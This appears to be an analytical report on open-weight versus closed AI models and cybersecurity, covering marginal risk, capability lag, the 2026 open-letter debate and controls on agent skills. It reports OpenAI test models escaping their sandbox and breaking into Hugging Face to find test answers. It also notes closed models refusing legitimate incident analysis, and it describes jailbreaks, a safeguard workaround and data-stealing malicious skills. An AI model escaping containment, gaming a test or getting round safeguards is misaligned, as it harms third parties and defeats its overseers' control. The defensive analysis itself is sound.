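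Anthropic normally can't see how people use models running on their own systems, but two of its cases give a glimpse. A consultant who seems to have worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local model, so banning the consultant stopped further help from Claude but left the system working. In the other case, a military researcher in China built software for choosing which radars and air defences to attack, and connected it to a model on an internal network.

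Anthropic does not say whether these local models were open-weight, though models that people run themselves usually are. It knows about them only because both users also had Claude accounts. Neither user was an ordinary criminal, so we can learn little from these cases about how often criminals run such models.

Criminals have reasons to choose either closed or open-weight models. Closed models are stronger, need no special hardware and cost nothing to someone with a stolen key, while a private copy of an open-weight model avoids monitoring and bans. Tests show that open-weight models will help with harmful requests. Researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions, and CBS News reports that it then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. A small number of known attacks with open-weight models is therefore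 weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Marginal risk

An open-weight model can help an attacker without its release making the world more dangerous, if the attacker could have gotten the same help from a search engine or an older model. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do. If people complete 30% of a dangerous task with existing tools and 34% with the new model, the release has added four percentage points.

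*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to a policy brief that asked people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed it into six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
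3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They also found that people who disagreed had often been studying different steps of the framework. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

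People can still disagree about which closed model to use as the baseline when judging how much an open-weight model helps attackers. An open-weight model as capable as Grok 4.5 would add little to what attackers could get from Grok 4.5 for $58, but it would add a lot if the baseline were an equally capable closed model that has withstood every attack so far. An evaluator who compares only abilities ignores the closed models' safeguards.

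OpenAI used marginal risk to decide whether to release gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. It delayed the release in July for more safety testing. Its researchers then trained the model on malicious tasks to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave more weight to added harm than in earlier releases because they would have few ways to intervene after release.

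OpenAI compared a maliciously trained version of gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not give those three the same training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and released it.

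Özcan and colleagues call this a "moving target", because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk, each might be accepted as a small change, but together they raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI also set its own standard, and no outside body oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

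A company can argue that withholding its model achieves nothing if attackers can download an equivalent from someone else. That is a fair reason for a single release, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable. Showing that would require comparing each model with the models available on a fixed date, or with a fixed level of danger, as well as with its current rivals.

Fine-tuning can make a released model more dangerous, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes agreeing in advance on changes that would trigger a new evaluation. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint.

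### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap in general ability between open and closed models is shrinking. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The most recent estimate, made by Raschka in December 2026, is 93 days.

The most careful published measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking is from July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten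 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI also found a lag of about four months in hacking and about six months in overall ability. Both institutes tested GLM-5.2 with its original refusal training, and AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do.

The lag seems to be longer for complete attacks than for separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of challenges that required a long chain of steps, although it often completed the first few steps. An expert attacker could perhaps take over where it failed, but a novice could not.

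A single number also does not show sudden jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview showed one of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. It scored 57% on CAISI's test of building browser attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match that advance.

They have improved since. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Axios noted that this was higher than Claude Fable 5's score. On a broader index of useful work, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

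When an open-weight model catches up, it may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What is a six-month delay worth?

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Without a gate, attackers would use it to exploit 100 a month. The provider's gate stops 90% of attempts, so attackers exploit ten a month. After six months, an equally able open-weight model appears, and attackers begin exploiting 100 a month. Once an attacker exploits a flaw or a defender fixes it, it no longer counts among those remaining.

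| Flaws that defenders fix each month | Exploited without the gate | Exploited with the gate | Prevented by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 667 | 487 | 180 |
| 100 | 500 | 230 | 270 |
| 150 | 400 | 76 | 324 |

If defenders fix nothing, keeping the model closed only delays the damage, because attackers eventually reach every flaw. If defenders fix 100 flaws a month, keeping it closed reduces the number exploited by more than half. Each month of delay then prevents 45 flaws from being exploited, so a three-month delay would prevent 135, compared with 270 for a six-month delay.

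In practice, some attackers who were denied access to the closed model would use a weaker one in the meantime, which would reduce the benefit of keeping it closed. But defenders might work faster if the closed model helped them before attackers had anything equivalent, which would increase the benefit.

The result is different for harms that don't use up a limited supply of targets. If scammers could make 100 successful attempts a month indefinitely, the same gate would prevent 540 of them in its six months, whatever anyone else did. That is 23% of the total over two years and 9% over five.

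For rare disasters, delaying attackers' access to a model's abilities is useful mainly because it gives time for a warning. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open models' lag of about six months lets closed developers raise the alarm and prepare. It predicts that governments will do little until a small disaster happens, and then act forcefully. That pattern seems plausible for hacking, where attacks are frequent enough to provide early warnings. But the post concedes that bioterrorism is so rare that AI could go from slightly useful to extremely dangerous before anyone tried it. Preparation would then have to rely on tests of closed models rather than on experience of attacks.

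Developers can add to the delay. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. In the example, where defenders fix 100 flaws a month, two extra weeks would keep attackers from exploiting about 20 flaws.

Anthropic has gone further with its closed models. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Better filters would stop more of the attempts that now get through. The pause may also slow copying, since Anthropic had reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public could not use. It does not slow a rival that can develop the same abilities through its own research.

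## Does openness help defenders as much as attackers?

Supporters of open systems have long argued that defenders, like attackers, can study a published system. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved that under certain assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Those assumptions fit an agent's source code fairly well but fit model weights and extension registries badly.

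### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson classed systems as open or closed by how hard it is to find their flaws, so his result applies to more than source code. He began by noting that testers find the most obvious bugs first. After ten minutes they might find a bug that causes a failure about every ten minutes, and after half an hour one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so they take longer to find.

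Suppose a bug causes failures at a rate ε, so that the chance of nobody having found it after t hours of testing is e^(−εt). In a large program that people have already tested for a while, rare bugs far outnumber common ones, and the number with a rate close to ε is roughly K/ε. Adding up the failure rates of all the bugs that remain gives:

∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K is larger for worse code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate, but no realistic amount brings it to zero.

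Now suppose that opening the system makes everyone's search λ times as fast. In t hours, defenders do the work of λt hours, which cuts the failure rate to K/(λt). Attackers also search λ times as fast, so the rate at which they find a flaw is:

λ × K/(λt) = K/t

In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 4, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker would need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in the closed version. Defenders of the open version would have removed so many flaws that the same search would take 40,000 hours without the source code. Because the attacker has the source code, the search takes only 10,000 hours, the same as for the closed version.

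Anderson accepted that a company could gain an early advantage by testing with the source code and keeping it from everyone else. Attackers would then face a failure rate of K/(λt) without the compensating factor of λ they would gain from seeing the code. But he thought the advantage would fade. Once a product has tens of thousands of outside testers, their work soon outweighs what a few dozen employees did with the code, even if the testers can't see it and λ is as high as 100.

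### Where the balance breaks

The proof requires a large number of independent bugs, which people discover at random and fix as soon as they find them. Anderson knew that real systems are different and listed many ways in which one side can gain an advantage:

- **Slow repairs.** IBM once fixed bugs in its mainframes the eighth time customers reported them, and customers often put off installing updates in case they broke something. Anderson noted that most network attacks of the time used flaws for which a fix already existed.
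- **New methods of attack.** When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can read Linux's code to see whether it works there. Finding out whether it works on Windows takes longer.
- **Related bugs.** For about 20 years, few outsiders paid attention to the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others found so many more that the technology became largely ineffective.
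- **Better code and better reports.** Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work, and users of open software may report problems more usefully. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users to test it.
- **Company incentives.** Firms ship products early to win a market and keep quiet about flaws to protect their reputations. One vendor spent the whole grace period before Anderson's team published a flaw arguing about which department was to blame.

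Attackers also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours of searching. Defenders who searched for a million hours would find only about 1,000 bugs, so there would be about a 0.1% chance that they had already fixed the one the attacker found. Opening the code would make little difference to either side.

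Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, argued that secrecy works better against a first attack than against repeated ones. He compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives can tell others where it is. Attackers can repeatedly try to break into a computer and share what they learn, and outsiders often know more about security than the owner does. Swire therefore concluded that openness is more often the right choice for computers than for military bases.

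He acknowledged that secrecy can stay useful in two ways. A defender can keep filling in old pits and digging new ones, so that an old map no longer helps attackers. A defender can also use a hidden camera, which, unlike a pit, stays hidden when it works.

Attackers repeatedly probe a closed model's classifiers and share the jailbreaks that work, but the provider can change the classifiers between attempts and monitor accounts without revealing what it looks for. Anthropic, for example, retains customer data from its Fable models for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't change the safeguards on their copies or monitor how they use them.

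Swire also warned that government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society. Secrecy can help a closed provider, but not all of its secrecy necessarily does.

### Which parts of the result apply to AI?

Anderson's result fits agent programs best. OpenClaw is ordinary software. Attackers and researchers both look for its flaws, and its developers fixed several within days of hearing about them. The main difference from the theory is that a fix protects only the owners who install it.

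Access to source code may also matter less than it used to. After its own models broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. If AI makes closed software nearly as easy to search for flaws as open software, λ falls towards 1 and hiding the code makes little difference to attackers or defenders.

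For model weights, the answer depends on whether the risk is to the user or to third parties. A model's weakness to prompt injection is somewhat like a bug, because the user wants it fixed and can install a better version if the developer trains one. But the theory requires weaknesses to be independent, and these are not. One universal jailbreak of the kind FAR.AI searched for is worth far more to an attacker than one ordinary bug.

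The result doesn't hold for misuse, because the attacker has their own copy of the model. Even if defenders find every way of getting the model to help with an attack, they can't fix that copy, and the attacker has no reason to install a safer version. Openness therefore speeds up the attacker's search by λ but gives defenders no matching benefit. Often the model has no defect to fix, since a model that can find a serious flaw in a web browser is working correctly whether its user wants to repair the browser or attack people through it.

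A registry fails the test for a different reason. Whoever writes a malicious skill already knows the attack and doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw. Defenders also can't use up a limited stock of malicious skills by finding them, because the ClawHavoc attackers could upload another near-identical copy in minutes.

An open registry helps both defenders and attackers. Koi and the academic teams could measure what share of ClawHub's skills were malicious only because anyone can download them. Attackers can run OpenClaw's free scanning software on a skill before publishing it and keep changing the skill until it passes.

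### When a model does the searching

Anderson's formula is also useful for the software that people use models to attack and defend. A capable model speeds up the search for flaws in everyone's programs, so it matters whether attackers or defenders get it first.

Suppose defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours and keep testing it for 1,000 hours a month. With K = 1, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. Then a new model makes searching ten times as fast.

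- If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker's search immediately falls to 1,000 hours. Each month of defensive testing now counts for 10,000 hours, so the attacker needs 7,000 hours after six months and is back to 10,000 after nine.
- If defenders get the model six months before attackers do, the attacker already needs 7,000 hours on the day both sides have it.

Equal access therefore restores the balance eventually, but only after a dangerous period that giving defenders access first would mostly avoid. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its closed Mythos models from April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems by July. Anthropic found another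 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical severity.

These numbers are impressive, but they measure flaws found rather than fixed, and the calculation assumes that defenders fix everything immediately. CyberScoop cites three security organisations that expected attackers to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them, at least in the near term. If patching is the bottleneck, finding flaws faster helps attackers more than defenders.

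Anthropic has also tried to give defenders the flaws a model finds without giving them the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. The service would still help an attacker who passed off someone else's code as their own, but much less than direct access to the model would. A developer can't limit access this way if anyone can download the model's weights.

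The head start also goes only to the organisations a company selects. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs, and they often lack the staff and money to deal with thousands of reports. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help these maintainers, starting with a few large grants.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, a defender could not get the help it needed from closed models. The attack it faced began on July 9, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that restrict what customers can do with them.

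The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its production systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions.

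Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion. Its staff had detected the attack with help from a language model that sorts security alerts, and they wanted AI agents to analyse the record of it. That meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

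The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of days. The attack data, including references to stolen credentials, never left the company. GLM-5.2 was useful here because it would help with hacking tasks, which SaferAI had counted against it.

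The case is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders when they most need help. A filter based only on the text could not distinguish Hugging Face's defensive work from an attack. The case also shows that an open-weight model was good enough for this kind of work, even though stronger closed models existed.

The Hugging Face episode is much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers in general. Nobody knows how many attackers were using GLM-5.2 that month. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a very large model at short notice, which most victims would lack. As the main host of open models, it benefits if people conclude that openness helps defenders, though it did say the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

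The attackers' power didn't come from open weights either. Hugging Face had wondered whether the intruder was using an open-weight model or a jailbroken closed one, but the attack came from OpenAI testing its own closed models with their safeguards turned down. Restrictions on a commercial service don't bind the company that runs it. Closed weights did help afterwards, because OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it.

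### Have closed providers changed their rules?

Both companies have made it easier for approved defenders to get help, but their ordinary models still refuse most of this work.

OpenAI had offered verified defenders fewer restrictions since February 2026, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Hugging Face joined it only after the break-in. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it answered 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as how to combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, and the version available to defenders through another OpenAI programme, Daybreak Blue, answered only 2%. Defenders therefore needed access to the less restricted model to get most of these requests answered.

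Anthropic expanded its own Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. It now has three tiers:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams protecting their own systems, small security firms, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Companies' and governments' own testers, and security testing firms |
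| Specialized Access | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids, with the fewest blocks | A small group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government |

The first tier, Defense Access, covers what Hugging Face was trying to do, but it is less certain that it would have worked. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. But the challenges involved carrying out attacks, so they don't show how often Defense Access would block someone submitting records of an attack for analysis.

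A company that applies for Defense Access when it notices an intruder could easily get its answer after the intruder has gone. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only from 9 to 13 July. The programme also generally requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data, which removes one of the advantages Hugging Face found in its own copy of GLM-5.2. Anthropic was planning to let eligible companies store that data in cloud systems they control.

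SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep an open-weight model ready on their own machines. This is sensible for a defender who can afford it, whatever one thinks about releasing more powerful weights, because GLM-5.2 is already public.

OpenAI and Anthropic have become more permissive in some ways, but both continue to restrict cyber capabilities. On 1 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI would restrict the hacking abilities of its next model, which was substantially more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirms that the safeguards on its generally available models still block most security work. As models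 improve, the gap between what approved and unapproved defenders can do is likely to grow.

### The open letter

The dispute over open weights became much more heated in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's shock that the Chinese open-weight model came close to the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

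Microsoft organised an open letter in response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories around 28 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories include Google and OpenAI, which sell some of the leading closed models, as well as NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They make two main arguments for releasing the weights anyway.

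The first argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. Open models give many more people those abilities and let many teams look for weaknesses. This argument is most convincing where attackers already have what they need. A restriction would then mainly affect people who obey it, such as a hospital's security staff, while criminals kept using stolen keys or models they had already downloaded. Hugging Face's experience a week earlier was an obvious example.

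The second argument is that if society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories warn that such models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This dependence also weakens competition and gives customers less control over technology they rely on. The signatories ask the government to fund shared resources such as datasets and evaluation tools, expand access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

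Neither argument shows that every model should be open. Defenders' need for comparable abilities is a reason to give them access, but a verification programme can also do that if it is broad and fast enough. The letter compares AI with open-source software to suggest that transparency makes AI safer, but weights can't be repaired once an attacker has them.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that these models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control.

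He objected that the proposed ban would not address the dangers that worry him most. The first is that an authoritarian government might build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret, so it hardly matters whether the model is open. The second is that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could increase that risk, because their use is very difficult to monitor and nobody can withdraw them, but that testing should settle whether they do. Either way, stopping legitimate American businesses from using the models would do nothing to prevent such attacks, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses.

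Amodei proposed three other measures:

1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and act against smuggling.
2. Stop companies from copying closed models on an industrial scale through distillation.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

Amodei disagreed most sharply with the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes a long time even in an emergency. In Anderson's terms, both sides might discover the danger at the same moment, but only the attacker could act on it immediately. The letter's examples come from software, where a repair can take only days, so Amodei's point is serious even if the signatories are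 right about hacking.

Amodei's proposed testing would protect people only if somebody could stop the release of a model that fails, which for an open-weight model would amount to banning that release. An American rule alone would not bind developers in China, who make the best open-weight models. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

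The two sides agree on more than the argument in the press suggested. Both oppose a blanket ban on open weights, and both want evaluations and narrower legal measures against improper copying. They disagree about how much evidence a restriction should require. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested for danger before anyone can download them. Waiting for harm makes sense when the first incidents are likely to be small and repairable, but much less sense when the harm could be a pandemic or nobody can undo the release.

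Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips and Microsoft rents computers to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei's opposition to the ban is some evidence against this, since he pointed out that it would have protected American AI companies from competition. Large companies might still find mandatory tests easier to afford, though he welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

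### Single points of failure

The signatories had a recent example of what can happen when many people depend on one gatekeeper. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the directive came from the Commerce Department. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

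According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter contained no details, but the company understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that defenders did so every day. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The order lasted 18 days. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

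Gatekeeping protects third parties by denying attackers access, but for 18 days it also denied the models to everyone else, including defenders and potential victims. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that no fix could block the behaviour in question without making the model less useful for defence. Other researchers expected Chinese developers and state-backed hackers to keep using similar tools.

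A shared provider makes such failures larger, even if it doesn't make them more frequent. Imagine 100 hospitals, each of which loses its AI system on one day in 100. If they run separate systems that fail independently, an average of one hospital is affected each day, and it can ask the others for help. If they share a provider, all 100 lose the system on the same day. The number of lost days is the same, but the shared failure is much more dangerous because no hospital has a working system with which to help the others.

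Open weights protect against this kind of shutdown, but not against shared weaknesses. If all 100 hospitals ran their own copies of the same model, an attacker who found a way to manipulate one copy could try it on the other 99, and each hospital would have to defend itself separately. Using a variety of models reduces that danger. Openness alone doesn't produce that variety, though open weights make it cheaper to keep a second model in reserve.

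Concentration also gives a few companies power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models is now a source of advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Under Anthropic's October rules, individual researchers can't get Red Team Access. A foreign electric utility that wanted the least restricted access to test its own grid would need the approval of an American company that consults the US government.

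US policy in mid-2026 did not clearly favour open or closed models. In June the administration interrupted access to two closed models and signed what CyberScoop called a "scaled-back" executive order on AI security. By late July, officials were considering restricting Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reports that several leaders of American AI companies opposed the idea, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, although he did not reject it outright. Amodei noted that the administration had also moved towards testing models before release.

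A ban of that kind would limit the independence that open weights provide. During the June order, an American company with its own copy of a Chinese model could have kept using it. Under the ban officials discussed in July, the copy would still have worked, but using it would have been illegal.

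## Which controls reduce the attack surface without closing the ecosystem?

An agent can let anyone publish or install skills but restrict what those skills can do while running, whereas a ban on a model restricts who may use it. In tests, restrictions on skills reduce attacks on users, though each leaves gaps that others must cover. They do much less to stop a user who wants to harm someone else. Open-weight models have no real equivalent, because people who hold the weights can usually undo a restriction.

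### Permission lists that the agent enforces

The list of tools in a SKILL.md file doesn't stop a skill from using other tools. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces permissions like those of Android apps. Each skill declares the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website. Before the agent uses a tool, SkillGuard works out which permission the action requires and blocks the action if the skill didn't declare it. If the action runs a script, a small separate agent first reads the script to see what it would do.

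One skill in their test edits Word documents. The attack added a "backup" step, whose script sent the document to an attacker's server. The skill's list didn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script. Pan and colleagues ran 50 skills on three coding agents, each with a subtle attack like this one and with a more blatant version:

| Agent | Subtle attacks that succeeded | Blatant attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
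|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% without SkillGuard, 54% with it | 56%, then 36% | 92.9%, unchanged |
| Codex CLI | 24%, then 6% | 48%, then 14% | 97.6%, then 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4%, then 2% | 6%, then 4% | 70.7%, unchanged |

SkillGuard also made the agents process about a quarter more text. Real users might stop more attacks than this, because the testers automatically approved everything a skill declared. But the researchers wrote the lists to fit the harmless versions of the skills, whereas someone who publishes a malicious skill also writes its list and can declare network access. The lists therefore work best against later tampering, or when a reviewer checks them. They also help with other controls because, as Li and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for a skill that doesn't state what it needs.

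A fixed list can't show whether an action suits the user's request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work", which records work sessions and charts them. When a user asks only for the chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history. The paper calls an action over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or the task still succeeds without it. By that definition, 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) were over-privileged, a figure that includes careless design as well as attacks. Rewriting skills so that such actions ran only if the task called for them cut the number of over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task tested still worked.

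Somebody has to write the permission lists, and AI models are not yet good at it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't need.

### Sandboxes and withheld secrets

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. A sandbox limits the damage even if a skill's permission list is wrong or missing.

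Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox lets them connect only to approved sites. Both limits are necessary, because without the network limit a hijacked agent could send out any key it could read, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox and connect to anything. Anthropic published the code, so makers of open agents can use the same sandbox.

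OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that sandboxed tools run without a network connection and by default see only a separate workspace. They don't inherit the access keys in the computer's environment settings, and OpenClaw refuses to share folders that usually hold credentials with the sandbox. With the sandbox on, these defaults should have stopped the fake weather skill that sent OpenClaw's settings file to an outside address, because the skill could not have read the file or connected to the address.

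Sandbox restrictions also stop many useful skills. Installing software fails without network access, and an owner whose skill needs Node, a common program for running JavaScript, has to build a custom sandbox. Owners can let chosen tools run outside the sandbox, but those tools then lose its protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because people have to configure each new ability.

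An assistant needs access to its owner's accounts to be of much use, but it can use an account without holding the password. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent has only a limited credential for the site that stores the user's code. A program outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that an attacker can't steal credentials that never enter the sandbox. The attacker could still make the agent put bad code in the permitted branch, but could not take the real credential and use it elsewhere. Credentials are a common target. Li and colleagues mention a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected keys and tokens from developers' machines.

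A sandbox's main weakness is the connections it has to allow. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that a sandbox can't prevent every hidden side effect within the permissions it grants. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 through the program that supplied their software packages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise its own designs. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw in 47 attack scenarios, and no configuration stopped even a third of the sandbox escape attempts.

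### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

An agent can also ask its user before doing anything risky. In principle this stops any attack the user would recognise, but people soon stop reading the prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but real users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts.

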